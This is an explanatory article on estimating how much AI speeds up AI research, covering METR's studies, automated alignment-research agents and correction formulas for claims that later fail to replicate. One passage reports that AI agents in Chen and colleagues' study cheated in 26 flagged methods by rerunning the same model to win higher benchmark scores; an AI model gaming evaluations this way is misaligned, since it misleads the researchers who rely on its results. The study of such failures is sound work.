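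A longer time horizon doesn't speed up research proportionally. In a tabletop exercise, three METR researchers planned two days of work as if they had models with a horizon of about 200 hours, 17 times that of the best models in February 2026. Most estimated that they would work 3 to 5 times as fast. Kwa, who ran the exercise, noted that a factor of 3 would make speed proportional to the horizon raised to the power 0.39. Doubling the horizon would then raise speed by about 31%. The players were guessing, and the exercise produced no findings that could be checked.

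The most detailed study of a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully re-examine the estimate.

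| Estimate | What it counts | Result | When the count is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | Value, as respondents judge it | 1.4 to 2 | When the respondent answers |
| METR's second experiment | Hours per task | About 1.04 to 1.2 | When the developer finishes |
| Parameter decomposition forecast | Expected pace of work | 3 to 5, later 1.5 to 2 | Before the work is done |
| Kwa's calculation | Merged code, assuming equal quality | Over 2 | When the code is merged |
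| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Improvement on well-defined tasks | About 2 | When the model is scored |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Length of task a model can complete | Rapid improvement | When the task is graded |

### A headline gain and its transfer tests

Researchers can test a result on new data before they publish it, which gives an early indication of whether it will last. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described agents working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

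PGR = (strong model's score after training − weak model's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat tasks. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97, about 4.2 times the human result. The agents' work cost around $18,000.

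The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics. On coding it scored 0.47, twice the human baseline, compared with the agents' fourfold advantage on the chat tasks. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tried only one idea there, with a simple scoring method, so the approach might still work in production. These results show that a multiplier can depend heavily on the task and model used to measure it.

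*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported better transfer in August. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each method had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and another benchmark was kept hidden from the agents for testing. For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in nearly all simulated conversations. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

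The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would typically be about 5 points above their true level. In 26 of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating, agents exploited this randomness by rerunning the same model to try for a higher score.

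The methods may also have weakened instruction following, though the tests couldn't confirm this. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but a method failed the capability check only if the drop was roughly 11 to 13 points or more. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That trial optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score, so it lacked the main study's independent test.

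The developers ran all of these tests themselves, so none was an independent replication. But they reported them alongside the headline results, and readers didn't have to wait months to learn that the April gain was smaller elsewhere. An interpretability researcher can similarly test a claim on new inputs or a second model, although there is rarely a single score to compare.

### Correcting for claims that fail

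The following correction is this reference's own. Let s be the raw speedup, measured in published claims, and let q_AI and q_0 be the shares of claims that eventually fail with and without AI. The speedup in claims that survive is

adjusted speedup = s × (1 − q_AI) / (1 − q_0)

Suppose AI triples the number of claims, and half of the AI-assisted claims will fail to replicate, compared with 30% of the others. Then 7 of every 10 claims made without AI survive, as do 15 of every 30 made with it, so the adjusted speedup is 3 × 0.5/0.7, or about 2.1.

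Nobody knows the true failure shares when the estimate is made, so a researcher might use the failures that are already public. Suppose that AI-assisted output doubles every six months, other output doubles every three years, and the mean lag is a year. Under the visible-failure formula, the visible shares are 0.21 and 0.24, and the correction gives 3 × 0.79/0.76, or about 3.1. This is almost 50% higher than the true figure, and higher than the raw speedup of 3. Correcting with only the known failures can therefore be worse than not correcting at all, because AI-assisted work seems slightly more reliable than other work when it is much less reliable.

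The formula suits counts of claims better than survey answers. A respondent who reports a value gain of 2 may already have allowed for some of the work being wrong, so the correction could count the same failures twice.

### Checking and wasted follow-up

The correction leaves out the time people spend checking claims and building on false ones. Let h be the hours needed to produce a claim, c the hours needed to check it, and w the hours that others spend following up a false claim before they learn that it is false. Then

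surviving claims per hour = (1 − q) / (h + c + qw)

Suppose a claim takes 100 hours without AI and 33.3 with it, a check takes 10 hours either way, and each false claim wastes 40 hours of follow-up. These numbers are invented. The failure shares are 30% and 50%, as before.

| Costs included | Without AI | With AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.7/100 | 0.5/33.3 | 2.1 |
| Research and checking | 0.7/110 | 0.5/43.3 | 1.8 |
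| Research, checking and wasted follow-up | 0.7/122 | 0.5/63.3 | 1.4 |

In this example, checking lowers the speedup because AI shortens the research but not the check, which grows from 9% to 23% of the combined time. Similarly, players in METR's tabletop exercise expected to spend their time understanding results and waiting for feedback, because their agents could carry out an idea almost at once. Kwa sketched a future project that would take about 42 days but need only about 8 hours of agent work, not counting the time to run evaluations.

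Wasted follow-up, w, depends on the replication lag. If the check comes before anyone builds on the claim, w is zero and the speedup stays at 1.8. With a lag of a year, several groups may have used the claim, and w could be much larger than 40 hours.

### Objections to the correction

Failure shares may be the same with and without AI, in which case they cancel in the simple formula. There isn't yet good evidence that AI-assisted interpretability claims fail more often. Human-written and agent-written studies did about equally well on MechEvalAgent's checklists, though these test the quality of a study rather than the truth of its claims. If AI reduced the failure share to 20%, the adjusted speedup would rise to 3.4.

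But equal failure shares don't cancel in the other calculations. If 30% of claims fail in both groups, with the same growth rates and lag as before, the visible shares are 12.6% and 24.4%, and the formula gives a speedup of 3.5 instead of the correct 3. The work of checking and follow-up doesn't cancel either. With the same 30% failure share in both groups, including that work reduces the speedup from 3 to 2.2.

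A failed claim can also teach researchers something. The failure of CCS, for example, showed that a probe can satisfy a logical formula without tracking truth. Many claims are also only partly wrong, and of the fourteen dated cases, seven were narrowed and one was refuted. To allow for this, we can give each failed claim a value v, where a surviving claim is worth 1:

adjusted speedup = s × (1 − q_AI + v·q_AI) / (1 − q_0 + v·q_0)

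If a failed claim is worth 0.3, the adjusted speedup rises from 2.1 to 2.5. But people learn from a failure only once they know about it. Until then, the false claim may mislead them, so its value could be negative. At −0.3, the speedup falls to 1.7. A claim's value can therefore change from negative to positive once a replication shows that it is false.

The most hopeful objection is that AI will speed up replication as well. In the example with visible failures, cutting the mean lag from a year to three months in both groups lowers the estimate from 3.1 to 2.6, closer to the true 2.1. AI can also reduce the hours spent on checking. If an agent does the check in one hour instead of ten, and nobody has yet built on the false claims, the speedup rises from 1.8 to 2.3.

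Checks before publication would help even more. Suppose agents remove 9 of the 15 false claims among the 30 AI-assisted ones, without removing any true ones. Researchers then publish 21 claims, of which 15 survive. The number of true findings hasn't changed, but the raw speedup is now 2.1, almost the same as the adjusted figure. It is uncertain how many false claims agents can catch, since so far they have mostly rerun existing code, and they may share blind spots with the models that wrote it.

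### Comparing safety with capabilities

Policymakers want to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up research that makes models more capable. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track both, for instance by comparing survey answers from safety teams and other teams. They suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. Chen and colleagues have a similar concern about failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, since an agent can't try hundreds of solutions to a problem that takes so long to observe.

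A comparison of speedups in capabilities and safety research is skewed if one field's false claims are exposed sooner. Suppose AI has the same effect on both fields, tripling the number of claims and raising the share that fail from 30% to 50%. If benchmarks expose false capability claims immediately, the measured speedup in capabilities research is 2.1. If interpretability claims take a year on average to fail publicly, counting only the failures visible so far gives a speedup of 3.1, and safety research appears to have sped up more.

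Counting only confirmed claims causes the opposite error, an underestimate of the speedup. Suppose a safety team makes 10 claims a year, starts using AI in January, and then makes 30 a year. Every claim gets its verdict exactly ten months after publication, so the verdicts in the first year with AI cover ten months of older claims and two months of new ones. With confirmation rates of 0.7 for older claims and 0.5 for new ones, the older claims yield 8.3 × 0.7 = 5.8 confirmations and the new ones 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, for a total of 8.3. Without AI there would have been 7, so the apparent speedup is 1.2, although the true one is still 2.1.

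Benchmarks give quick answers, but they don't settle every question about capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration on several capability measures but cautioned that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Some past gains also looked doubtful when researchers examined them more closely. According to an article carried by the engineering society SPE, Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 methods for pruning neural networks, and after fifty papers they still couldn't tell which method was best. Each method had benchmark results, but researchers hadn't compared the methods consistently.

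A fairer comparison would count safety and capability claims of the same age and test both on new data. Comparing surveys of the two kinds of team is easier, but it doesn't correct for how much sooner capabilities researchers get feedback. They often learn within a week or two that an idea failed, while an interpretability researcher may still be counting a false finding as valuable months later.

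### Estimates with a date and a revision

Statistical offices publish an early estimate of a quarter's growth in national income, then revise it as fuller records arrive. Users know the first figure is provisional, and economists can study how much such figures usually change. Speedup estimates could work the same way, with revisions as replications are completed.

Suppose AI-assisted and other claims all appear on one day, with a raw speedup of 3, eventual failure shares of 50% and 30% respectively, and exponentially distributed replication lags averaging a year. If q is a group's eventual failure share, the share of its claims that have failed by age t, in years, is q(1 − exp(−t)). Putting these shares into the correction at successive ages gives a series of speedup estimates for the same claims.

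| Time since publication | Failed, with AI | Failed, without AI | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 3.0 |
| 6 months | 19.7% | 11.8% | 2.7 |
| 1 year | 31.6% | 19.0% | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 43.2% | 25.9% | 2.3 |
| 3 years | 47.5% | 28.5% | 2.2 |
| Eventually | 50% | 30% | 2.1 |

Because both groups are the same age, growth in output doesn't distort these figures. The estimate is still too high at first, but each revision brings it closer to the final value. After a few such series, researchers could estimate the likely revision and publish it with the first figure.

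METR (2026) already revised its time horizons in January 2026, after expanding its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Outsiders have since made their own estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, so progress through that range is easier than the increase in length suggests. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

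Anthropic's speedup estimate has also been revised. The company's public risk report of August 2026 described the gain from AI as large but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

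A new speedup estimate may describe a later period instead of correcting the previous estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists estimates for Anthropic that rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9 within about six weeks. The last increase came from adding newer internal models, so part of it may reflect faster progress rather than a better measurement of the same period. An estimate therefore needs two dates, one for the work it covers and one for the evidence available when it was calculated.

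These revisions all came from new tasks, models or methods of analysis. To revise a speedup estimate for findings that later failed, someone has to recheck the findings. Chan and colleagues propose that companies collect the data by periodically checking what share of their AI-generated code and analyses turned out to be defective, and how closely people had supervised the work. They expect this to take more effort than their other measures of oversight, because a company would have to label AI-generated work when it is produced and return to it later.
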